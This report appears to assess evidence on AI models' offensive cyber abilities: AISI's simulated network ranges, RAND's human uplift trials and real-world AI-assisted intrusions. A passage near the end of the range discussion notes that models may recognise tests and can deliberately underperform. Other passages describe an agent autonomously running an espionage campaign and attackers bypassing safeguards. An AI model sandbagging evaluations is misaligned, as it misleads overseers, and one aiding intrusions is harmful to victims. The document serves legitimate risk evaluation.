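Most pre-release evidence about a model's danger comes from tests in which the model works without human help. The 2026 tests leave little doubt that the best models can break into a simulated company network. These tests are much weaker evidence about real attacks, partly because nobody was defending the simulated networks.

### Puzzles, real software and simulated networks

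The simplest tests are security puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. The model must exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. A computer can grade the answer, so researchers can run many puzzles and repeat each one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models completed just over 10% of its apprentice-level puzzles in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. No model could complete its expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

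Puzzles test one skill at a time, usually on a small scale. Asking a model to find a known flaw in real software, or to build an exploit for it, is closer to an attacker's work. Anthropic did this with Firefox. Tests with known flaws are easier to grade, but the model may have read about a published flaw during training. The security firm Irregular also tests models on real systems. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

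A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model has to carry out a whole attack. Real intrusions can take dozens of steps across many machines, and a model with all the necessary skills may still fail to combine them.

### AISI's 32-step range

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company. The model starts with access to the network and has to reach sensitive data in a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), so researchers can see how far a model got even if it did not finish.

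| Model | AISI's report | Complete attacks | Average steps, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | |

The April figure for GPT-5.5 comes from *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In AISI's May report, the model completed three of 10 attempts.

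Ten attempts is a small sample, so the success rates are uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes in 10 attempts, and 26% to 88% for six. The counts alone cannot establish that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better than the older one, or that either was better than GPT-5.5. There is other evidence that the newer version had improved. It completed a second range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system called Cooling Tower, in three of 10 attempts, while the older version had never finished it.

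The two companies' models also performed similarly on puzzles. On AISI's hardest set, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, Digital Today reported. AISI concluded that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Like Anthropic, AISI regarded the gains as a by-product of general progress (The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). If that is right, other developers will reach the same level whether or not they aim for it, and withholding one company's model will not keep the skill scarce for long.

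### How the computing budget changes a score

Language models read and write text in small fragments called tokens, and users typically pay by the token. Researchers usually cap the number a model can use in each attempt. AISI has allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for easier puzzles, 50 million for harder ones and 100 million for its ranges.

A higher token cap lets the model try more approaches and recover from more mistakes. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still getting further as it approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expects a bigger budget would have helped it more. In another AISI test, GPT-5.5 did not reliably solve one long task within 2.5 million tokens, but solved it on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. A score therefore applies only to the token budget used in the test, and an attacker who can pay for more tokens might do better.

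The software that gives a model tools and organises its work also affects scores. AISI found that the best such software in late 2024 raised success on a programming benchmark by almost 40% over a basic version, although the difference later shrank.

### Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI started building harder ranges. It spent five months on Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no deliberate route for an attacker to find. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

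On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The attacks were cheap. At the median, a run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were $429 and 42.6 hours. The fastest run cost about $50 and took 5 hours and 18 minutes (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

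AISI gave the models a goal but no hints. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's view that both models met its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model can meet this threshold by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

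However, a setup error made the test easier than AISI had intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models began with access to internal systems, though without login details. The runs therefore cannot show whether the models could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. AISI had also turned off one set of Windows security features, which did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest updates.

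Other features of the test made it harder than many real attacks. The network was small and had none of the forgotten old systems that intruders often find in real companies. The NCSC noted that the network may have been more secure than those of many companies (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*). AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)), since more computing power, better tools or a human guide could improve the results.

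### Time horizons

To compare models over a longer period, AISI uses a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need. It indicates difficulty, so a model with a one-hour horizon does not necessarily work for an hour.

AISI estimates how long an expert would need for each task in a set of self-contained hacking exercises. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, researchers timed people on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. They then use a model's successes and failures to calculate the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, that length was 16 minutes.

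In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At that rate the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with less than threefold at the earlier rate.

The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The nonprofit METR found a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering. Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals, found 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. But these groups use similar methods, so their estimates could share errors.

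Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. An increase from 16 minutes to eight hours is almost five doublings, which would take about 23 months at the February rate. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by May 2026 Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks estimated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. This comparison exaggerates the acceleration if Sonnet 4.5 was behind the best models of its day, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

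AISI could not tell in May whether the two models were a one-off break from the earlier trend or the start of a faster one. The autonomous compromise of Zero Energy makes a one-off break less likely. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reported that progress during 2026 outran AISI's forecasts even though AISI kept raising them.

### A long trend or a sudden jump

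Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported group whose six members include Anthropic and OpenAI. He told a congressional subcommittee on 4 June that the latest models' cyber abilities followed a long trend and should not have been a surprise. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) cites a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on a programming benchmark would reach 87% in early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos later scored 93%.

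He also described steady progress in finding flaws in real software. In 2024 an AI agent found and fixed a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, during a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In spring 2025 researchers at Berkeley used leading models to find 15 previously unknown flaws, and that summer Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found about 20.

This evidence supports Meserole on the direction of progress better than on its speed. The benchmark measures programming rather than hacking, and its scores cannot exceed 100%, which leaves little room for a jump. The increase from 20 flaws to the thousands Anthropic reported in April 2026 also looks like more than steady growth, although Anthropic may have searched far more code. AISI's time horizons measure hacking more directly, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are well above the earlier trend.

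Steady progress on the individual steps of an attack can produce a sudden rise in how often the whole attack succeeds. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model has the same chance of success at each, and a single failure ends the attempt. If the chance per step is 90%, the whole attack succeeds 3% of the time (0.9³²). At 95% per step it succeeds 19% of the time, and at 98%, 52% of the time. Real models can retry a step, so these figures only illustrate the pattern.

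AISI's April results fit this pattern. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, moderately more than Opus 4.6's 16, but it finished the range three times and Opus 4.6 never did. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also depends on the test. The success rate rose from 15% to 38% on Irregular's challenges, and from zero to 100% of completed runs on Zero Energy.

Claims of a sudden jump need to specify what jumped. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is good evidence that Anthropic did not have a unique breakthrough, but both companies could have made a large advance within weeks of each other.

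If Meserole is right, governments had time to prepare, which weakens the case for improvised measures like the June export controls. That does not make the models less dangerous, and he told Congress that the threat was real. Even when the trend is known, it is hard to predict when a model will pass a particular test. AISI had followed these abilities for three years and still misjudged how long Zero Energy would last. The NCSC, which had helped with the range, responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

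### Tests that wear out

A test becomes less useful for measuring progress when the best models get nearly everything right. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking puzzles. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on another test, ExploitBench, according to Mathrubhumi. AISI's time-horizon tasks are also nearly too easy for the best models. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and AISI keeps its low token cap partly because the best models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

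When models score at or near 100% on a test, the test can still confirm that they have an ability, but it can't show how much better one model is than another. It is therefore a poor measure of marginal risk. If a new model and a free open-weight one both score 100%, the new model might be no more capable, or it might be able to do far harder tasks that the test doesn't include.

Replacing tests is slow. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, and a model then solved it in five hours. Any release rule that relies on a particular range would need a supply of replacements, which people would have to build before they knew what the next models could do.

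### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones had no security staff or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. A model could therefore finish the range with a clumsy approach that would fail at a company where staff noticed the alarms and cut off the intruder.

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no human or AI responded to alerts. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. The median run took 15 hours, which might give such a team time to notice the attack. Many schools and small firms have nobody watching at night, so the lack of defenders in the test matters less when applying the result to them.

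Attackers may also use a model differently from researchers. AISI disabled the Astra models' safeguards, whereas a criminal using the public version would have to get past them and avoid the provider's monitoring. The criminal would also have to get into the network first. But a skilled person could steer the model when it got stuck, and AISI did not measure how much difference this would make.

Criminals can also choose many targets. If a model could break into only one company in 50, someone who used it against 1,000 companies would still expect to get into about 20. A low success rate on a single network could therefore still mean many victims, if the attempts were cheap and the provider did not stop them.

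Scores may also mislead because some models recognise when they are being tested, as Bengio and colleagues warned. AISI found that some models could deliberately underperform when researchers told them to. Its trends report, which covers models up to October 2025, found no evidence of models trying this unprompted. Underperforming would make a model's score too low, but recognising a test could also raise the score if the model would attack a simulated company but refuse to attack a real one.

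### What high and low scores establish

A high score on a range shows that a model can complete that attack with the given tools and budget when nobody intervenes. The score can mislead if the test has a fault, as Zero Energy's starting position did, or if the model has already seen the answers. The score does not measure the share of real attacks that would succeed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats the 32-step range as the best public proxy for the ability to carry out a long attack unaided, but not as a direct estimate of criminals' success.

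Conclusions about real companies also require evidence about their defences. The NCSC thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. It based this judgement partly on the security practices it commonly sees, and did not say how large the share might be.

A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the model may have failed due to the test's conditions. In April, Mythos Preview did not finish the industrial range because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment. AISI warned that this result did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, and the newer version completed the range a month later.

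Low scores are more reassuring if they stay low when researchers give the model larger budgets, better tools and expert guidance. Even then, they apply only to the version tested. GPT-5.6 Sol could not complete the Zero Energy attack on its own under AISI's conditions, but a skilled hacker might still have got much further with its help.

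## What trials with human participants show

Testing a model alone cannot show how much it improves people's performance. Researchers measure this in uplift trials, which compare participants who have access to AI with participants who do not. In a trial for AISI, the US research organisation RAND found no clear gain in completed attacks from access to AI. Four weeks after publishing this result, RAND reported that newer AI agents could complete the same challenges with almost no human help.

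### How an uplift trial works

Researchers first decide whose abilities to measure. They cannot recruit real criminals, so they use stand-ins such as students or security staff, who have different motives and no fear of arrest. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials. The trials they discussed had a median of 110 participants, mostly people the researchers could easily reach through partner organisations, social media or direct invitations.

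Participants' experience with AI also affects the result. One interviewee, who worked at an AI company, expected complete beginners to gain little from AI at first but possibly much more after six months of practice. Researchers can train everyone beforehand or make sure both groups contain similar numbers of experienced users.

Researchers assign participants by chance to groups with or without access to AI. With enough participants, this makes the groups similar on average in everything except that access. The hacking contest NeuroGrid shows why this matters. It had 120 active teams with AI agents and 958 without, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026). About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others. But nobody assigned the teams by chance, and people who can set up an agent may be better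 at hacking anyway. Hack The Box, which hosted the contest, said its competition data "do not establish that AI caused teams to perform better", according to ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026).

Trial tasks have to be hard enough for AI to make a difference. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recommend choosing a task that hardly anyone can do without AI. If most of the comparison group succeeds, a trial can miss real uplift. They also suggest splitting the work into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed an earlier one, so that researchers can see where AI helped.

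The comparison group usually has internet access but no AI, and researchers have to enforce that restriction. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave participants laptops that blocked AI tools for the comparison group, but four of the 76 people in that group admitted to using AI occasionally. If AI helps, such cheating makes uplift look smaller. Participants also know whether they have AI, which may affect how hard they try, but researchers can keep the people who grade the results from knowing who had it.

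The model may change during a trial. A researcher planning a cyber study told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing many more requests, although its name had stayed the same. If the model changes partway through, the trial no longer measures the effect of a single product.

The simplest outcome is the share of each group that finishes the task, and uplift is the difference between the two shares. In the pilot study by Romero-Severson and colleagues, three of five people with AI completed a laboratory procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of five without it, an uplift of 40 percentage points. But if AI made no difference and four of the ten people would have succeeded anyway, chance alone would give the AI group a lead at least that large about 26% of the time.

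Researchers report a confidence interval, which is a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. They usually call a result statistically significant when a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time if AI had no effect.

### RAND's trial for AISI

AISI commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. The researchers gave half of them AI tools and assigned the rest to groups without AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

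The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of steps that made up a complete attack. The participants included novices and "technical" people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. They had eight hours to work on the challenges. They used the models as chatbots, so they had to carry out the advice themselves.

AI generally had no statistically significant effect on the number of completed attacks. On the easiest attack chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

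RAND's summary gives no confidence intervals for these figures, but they must be wide with so few people. If there were 39 novices in each group, and 20% finished without AI and 38% with it, the 95% confidence interval for this 18-point gain would run from about −2 to 38 points. AI might have made no difference, or almost tripled the share of novices who finished. The gap between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors in both estimates.

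Still, novices plausibly gain more from AI than skilled people do. Aguirre and colleagues note that other studies have found AI narrowing the gap between less and more skilled people. In the NeuroGrid data, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams overall but 1.69 times among the top 5%, which is a similar pattern but doesn't establish the cause.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would help throughout an attack. They think AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. If real criminals respond the same way, AI might increase the number of people who try hacking more than it increases each person's chance of success. A trial that counts only completed attacks would miss this effect, because everyone in it has already agreed to try.

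Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but neither result was statistically significant. Comparing only the people who finish can also understate how much AI helps. If AI allows some weaker participants who would otherwise have failed to finish slowly, their times lower the AI group's average speed. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem because their analysis of speed included people who never finished.

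Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those participants needed at least three follow-ups, which slowed them down. The trial therefore measured help from models with at least some safeguards, and the same models without safeguards might have helped more.

The researchers recommended that AI companies avoid helping new would-be attackers but continue to develop advanced cyber abilities. They said companies' security teams should keep patching known flaws and prepare for attackers who give up less easily, and regulators should require developers to report how much uplift their models might provide. RAND also wants AI companies and security researchers to build a shared database linking misuse of AI with real malicious activity, which would help show whether gains in trials lead to attacks.

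For future research, RAND recommends standard uplift tests that concentrate on bottlenecks, the tasks where a little help could quickly lead to many more successful attacks. An average over all tasks could hide a large gain at a bottleneck.

### Why a null result is not proof of no effect

A trial with too few participants can easily miss a real effect. Its power is the probability that it will produce a statistically significant result when an effect of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80%, which means missing one in five such effects. The table gives the number of people needed for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level.

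| Success in comparison group | Success with the AI under test | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 686 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 |
| 10% | 28% | 73 |
| 10% | 40% | 32 |
| 28% | 38% | 346 |

A doubling of the success rate from 10% to 20% would matter a great deal if many people were attempting attacks. RAND's trial had about 78 people in each group, and a trial of that size has only about a 42% chance of detecting such a doubling. With 39 people in each group, the chance falls to about 23%, and even a rise from 10% to 28% would have only about a 50% chance of being detected.

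The last row of the table matters most for release rules. To measure a new model's marginal risk, researchers have to compare it with the best public model. If 28% of people succeed with the public model and 38% with the new one, a trial needs 346 people per group to detect the difference. RAND compared people who had AI with people who didn't, and it offered several models, so its results cannot show how much risk any one release added.

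*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims that AI caused an effect, to reduce false alarms. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% at that level would take about 338 people per group, instead of 199 at the conventional 5% level. It also discourages verdicts of "significant" or "not significant" and emphasises estimates with confidence intervals. This approach is better for regulators because they need to know whether a large uplift is still plausible.

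Even a carefully planned trial can have too little statistical power, because researchers have to guess in advance how many people will succeed. Before their biology trial, Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the AI group to complete the main tasks. They calculated that 75 people per group would give them 90% power. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and only about 6% of participants completed them. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

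RAND's harder chains had a similar problem. If almost nobody finishes, a trial can rule out a very large effect but not a small one. If none of 78 people with AI completed an attack, for example, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%, or 400 successful attackers out of 10,000.

The 18-point gain still does not prove uplift, because RAND measured several outcomes across different groups and chains, and some large differences are likely to appear by chance. The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of August 2025 did not enable most novices to complete difficult attacks within eight hours. It does not show whether the chatbots substantially helped some novices with easier attacks.

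### Written and practical tasks

Biology trials suggest that AI helps people much more with written tasks than with practical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written and computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), though the researchers did not assign all conditions at random. Hong and colleagues tested practical skills by having 153 novices spend eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (interval 0.24 to 2.62). However, AI users got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups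 rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

The gap between advice and action is smaller in hacking than in laboratory work, because an AI agent can run the commands it recommends. RAND's participants had to copy advice between a chatbot and the target, understand error messages and decide what to try next, all of which an agent can do itself.

Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outperformed novices using models, which suggests that the novices did not know how to get the best answers. A trial of people with chatbots could therefore underestimate what a novice could achieve by handing the task to an agent.

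### RAND's retest with agents

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND gave its own challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and solving them all cost less than $20. The researchers used simple instructions that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and intervened only slightly, to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

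These models were already on sale to the public, unlike Mythos Preview. The researchers concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now carry out attacks that were beyond most novices and many technical people in 2025. They think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon.

But the retest had no participants and no control group, so it measured what agents could do, not uplift. Between the first trial and the retest, RAND removed the novices, replaced older models with newer ones, and replaced chatbots with agents, so the results cannot show how much each change contributed.

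The earlier trial provides a rough comparison. Almost nobody without AI completed the harder chains, so if novices could reliably get an agent to do so, the uplift on those chains would be close to 100 percentage points. Most novices could probably manage at least part of this, since the instructions were so simple. However, RAND's researchers knew the challenges and could recognise when something had gone wrong. A novice would have to install the software, notice when the agent was stuck and, in a real attack, find a suitable target.

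The agents also got some unplanned help. In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress another model had already made on the same system. That makes the result less useful as a measure of what the second model could do from scratch. It also points to a real danger, because companies that only partly clean up after an attack may leave something the next attacker's agent can use.

In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026), an undergraduate with no hacking experience directed an AI agent in attempting security puzzles and tried to come close to results from a national competition. The study gives some insight into how a beginner works with an agent, but it cannot measure uplift because it had only one participant and no comparison group.

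RAND's challenges may also soon be too easy for the best models. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests with active defenders who can detect an attack and respond. They warn that testing only attackers leaves out how much AI may help defenders. Such tests would cost more, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill, so researchers would need to report who the defenders were as well as the attackers.

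### Results that are old when they appear

RAND's first report came out on 28 May 2026, about nine and a half months after the newest models in the trial, which dated from August 2025. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task leading models could complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, that length would have doubled about twice (9.5 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 2.0), growing roughly fourfold, by the time the report came out.

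The growth would be a little over threefold at Lyptus Research's rate of one doubling every 5.7 months, and a little over twofold at AISI's older rate of one every eight months. Uplift itself need not have grown by the same amount, since people may use models badly or face other obstacles. But even the slowest rate implies that RAND was describing an earlier generation of models.

Faster publication would have solved only part of the problem. When the trial ended in January, its newest models were about five months old, long enough for one doubling at the fastest rate. Analysis, review and publication then took about four months. Lyptus also estimated that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones, The Decoder reported. So by late May, people could probably download models about as capable as those in the trial, and any restriction based on its findings would have come too late.

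Part of the biology trial's original analysis is now out of date. The trial did not find that AI helped novices complete the main tasks, and one explanation was that they lacked practical skill. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, reanalysed one of those tasks, in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 AI users as choosing correctly, but the laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method.

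Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on step could have been as high as 41%. Wrong advice from the models contributed to the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes. Newer models might therefore provide more uplift, but only a new trial with participants can confirm that.

An old trial can still be useful because it may show which tasks people find hard, how often they cheat and how they react to refusals. But it is dangerous to use its headline result to approve a much newer model. A finding of uplift stays relevant for longer, because a newer model is unlikely to be less helpful unless its developer has added safeguards.

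### A faster and better trial

Researchers could prepare the slowest parts of a trial before a new model arrives by keeping a pool of screened and trained participants, a library of tasks and a plan for analysing the results. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested that several organisations share the cost of the library, and that researchers try tasks on AI agents first to find faulty ones quickly. Agents cannot show how people will behave, so a small group of human testers would still have to check whether the tasks were too easy or too hard.

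A trial could then fit into the 30 days of early government access in the June executive order. For example, 700 people could work for eight hours each, half with the new model and half with the best public one. With 70 workstations, this would take ten working days and leave time for grading and analysis. Each group would have 350 people, slightly more than the 346 needed to detect a rise from 28% to 38%. RAND took about four months to run a trial with 157 people, so a larger trial in 30 days would require much more money and organisation.

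Participants should use the models as agents, since a sensible attacker would do the same. Researchers could also run the agents on the same tasks without participants. If novices working with agents did no better than the agents alone, their skill would add little, and the main question would be whether they could get access and find targets. If experts working with agents did much better, tests of models alone would underestimate the danger from skilled criminals.

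The targets should have defenders, and some trials should give those defenders AI too. A model that doubles attackers' success against an undefended network might give them no advantage against defenders who use the same model. Researchers should also record how far each person gets, not just whether they finish, because RAND learned more from the individual steps than from completions, as did Hong and colleagues.

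The developer would need to keep the model and its safeguards fixed throughout the trial. Researchers could also test a version without safeguards to find out how much protection the safeguards provide and what users could do if they bypassed them.

It helps to decide in advance what would count as meaningful uplift. Amazon researchers and outside experts did this in a study of plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). They set criteria for who could take part and which attacks to cover, and had experts grade the plans without knowing who had used AI. They confirmed meaningful uplift only for radiological attacks.

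Their design also has a weakness that a cyber trial should avoid. Some participants wrote a plan without AI on the first day and revised it with AI on the second, but the group without AI did not return for the second day. An improvement could therefore have come from the extra time. A third group had AI from the first day and provides a fairer test of whether AI helps people write a plan from scratch.

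Companies could also measure uplift through limited releases. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that companies often introduce products in stages because they cannot serve everyone at once. If 2,000 security workers applied for early access and a company had room for 1,000, it could choose them by lottery and compare how many flaws each group fixed, which would measure the benefit to defenders in their real jobs. Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners for the importance of their software, so a simple comparison with other companies could be misleading.

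Researchers should publish the main estimate and its confidence interval within weeks, along with the exact models, time limits and participants' skills. They could share sensitive task details only with vetted experts. When a developer updates its model, researchers could first rerun the tasks with agents, which takes hours, and then recruit people again if the agents did much better or completed a step that had stopped them before.

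## What attacks outside the laboratory show

By November 2026, criminals and state-linked hackers were using AI agents in real break-ins, and British officials thought such attacks had become much more common since September. It is less clear whether AI has increased the damage to victims, because nobody has produced a convincing estimate of how much damage the same attackers would have done without it.

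AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, but they rarely learn what happened to the victims of an attack. Investigators and governments hear from victims but often have to infer whether the attacker used AI. People who compile lists of incidents depend on what others choose to publish.

### What an AI company can see

Anthropic's staff can read what a hacker typed into Claude. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how far the model could help with the request, and up to 30 for the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in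 the next six.

The score ranks accounts by how much attention they deserve and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Because Guru and colleagues add the three parts together, someone who builds working malware but never uses it can still score highly.

A rising share also doesn't prove that there were more dangerous users. If Anthropic had found 100 riskier accounts in each half-year, a fall in the total from about 299 accounts to about 178 would have raised the share from 33.5% to 56.1%. Guru and colleagues believe the number of dangerous users is growing, but they studied only accounts with detailed enough records, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

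Requests for help with phishing fell by 8.6%, while requests for help with finding user accounts on a victim's network rose by 8.9% and with automated data theft by 6.2%. The two kinds of request that rose suggest that the person has already broken in, but such requests were still unusual. Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used Claude to move between machines inside a network, while 69% used it to develop malware and other tools.

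The highest score, 100, went to a group whose espionage campaign Anthropic made public in November 2025. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Claude did much of the work by itself, while people set the goals and directed the final theft of data. Some researchers doubted Anthropic's claim that the attack was 90% autonomous, according to headlines collected by the AI Incident Database. They could not easily check the claim because Anthropic held the records.

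Anthropic cannot see what hackers do with other companies' models or with open-weight ones. The study also ended just before the company announced Mythos Preview, so it describes misuse of weaker models.

### What investigators found

Google publishes regular reports on how attackers use AI, drawing on its own platforms and on cases from Mandiant, its subsidiary that investigates break-ins. Larsen's *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* reports that in the spring, Google's analysts identified for the first time a criminal group with a zero-day exploit that they believed AI had helped to develop. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before a fix is available.

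The third-quarter report described a faster attack, in which an intruder, probably after money, used an AI chatbot and a set of agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. Even so, Google had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*.

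On 16 November, Google reported in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026) that its analysts had found a system that turned newly released patches into exploits and launched them with no human involvement. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reported that the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google had previously described only early efforts that automated parts of this process, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*.

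Google had also seen several groups use free AI hacking frameworks during intrusions. These programs coordinate multiple AI agents, and their developers usually present them as tools for testing one's own defences. Criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups were experimenting with them.

One operator had automated the steps from a published patch to an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reported that Google still expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to be three to six months away. Most attackers were still using stolen credentials and unpatched systems. The attack frameworks exploited simple flaws and left many traces.

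It is also unclear how much damage the automated system did. It was labeled a pilot in its settings. Data stolen from victims was on the same server, but so were other attack tools, so the automated exploits may not have been responsible for the thefts.

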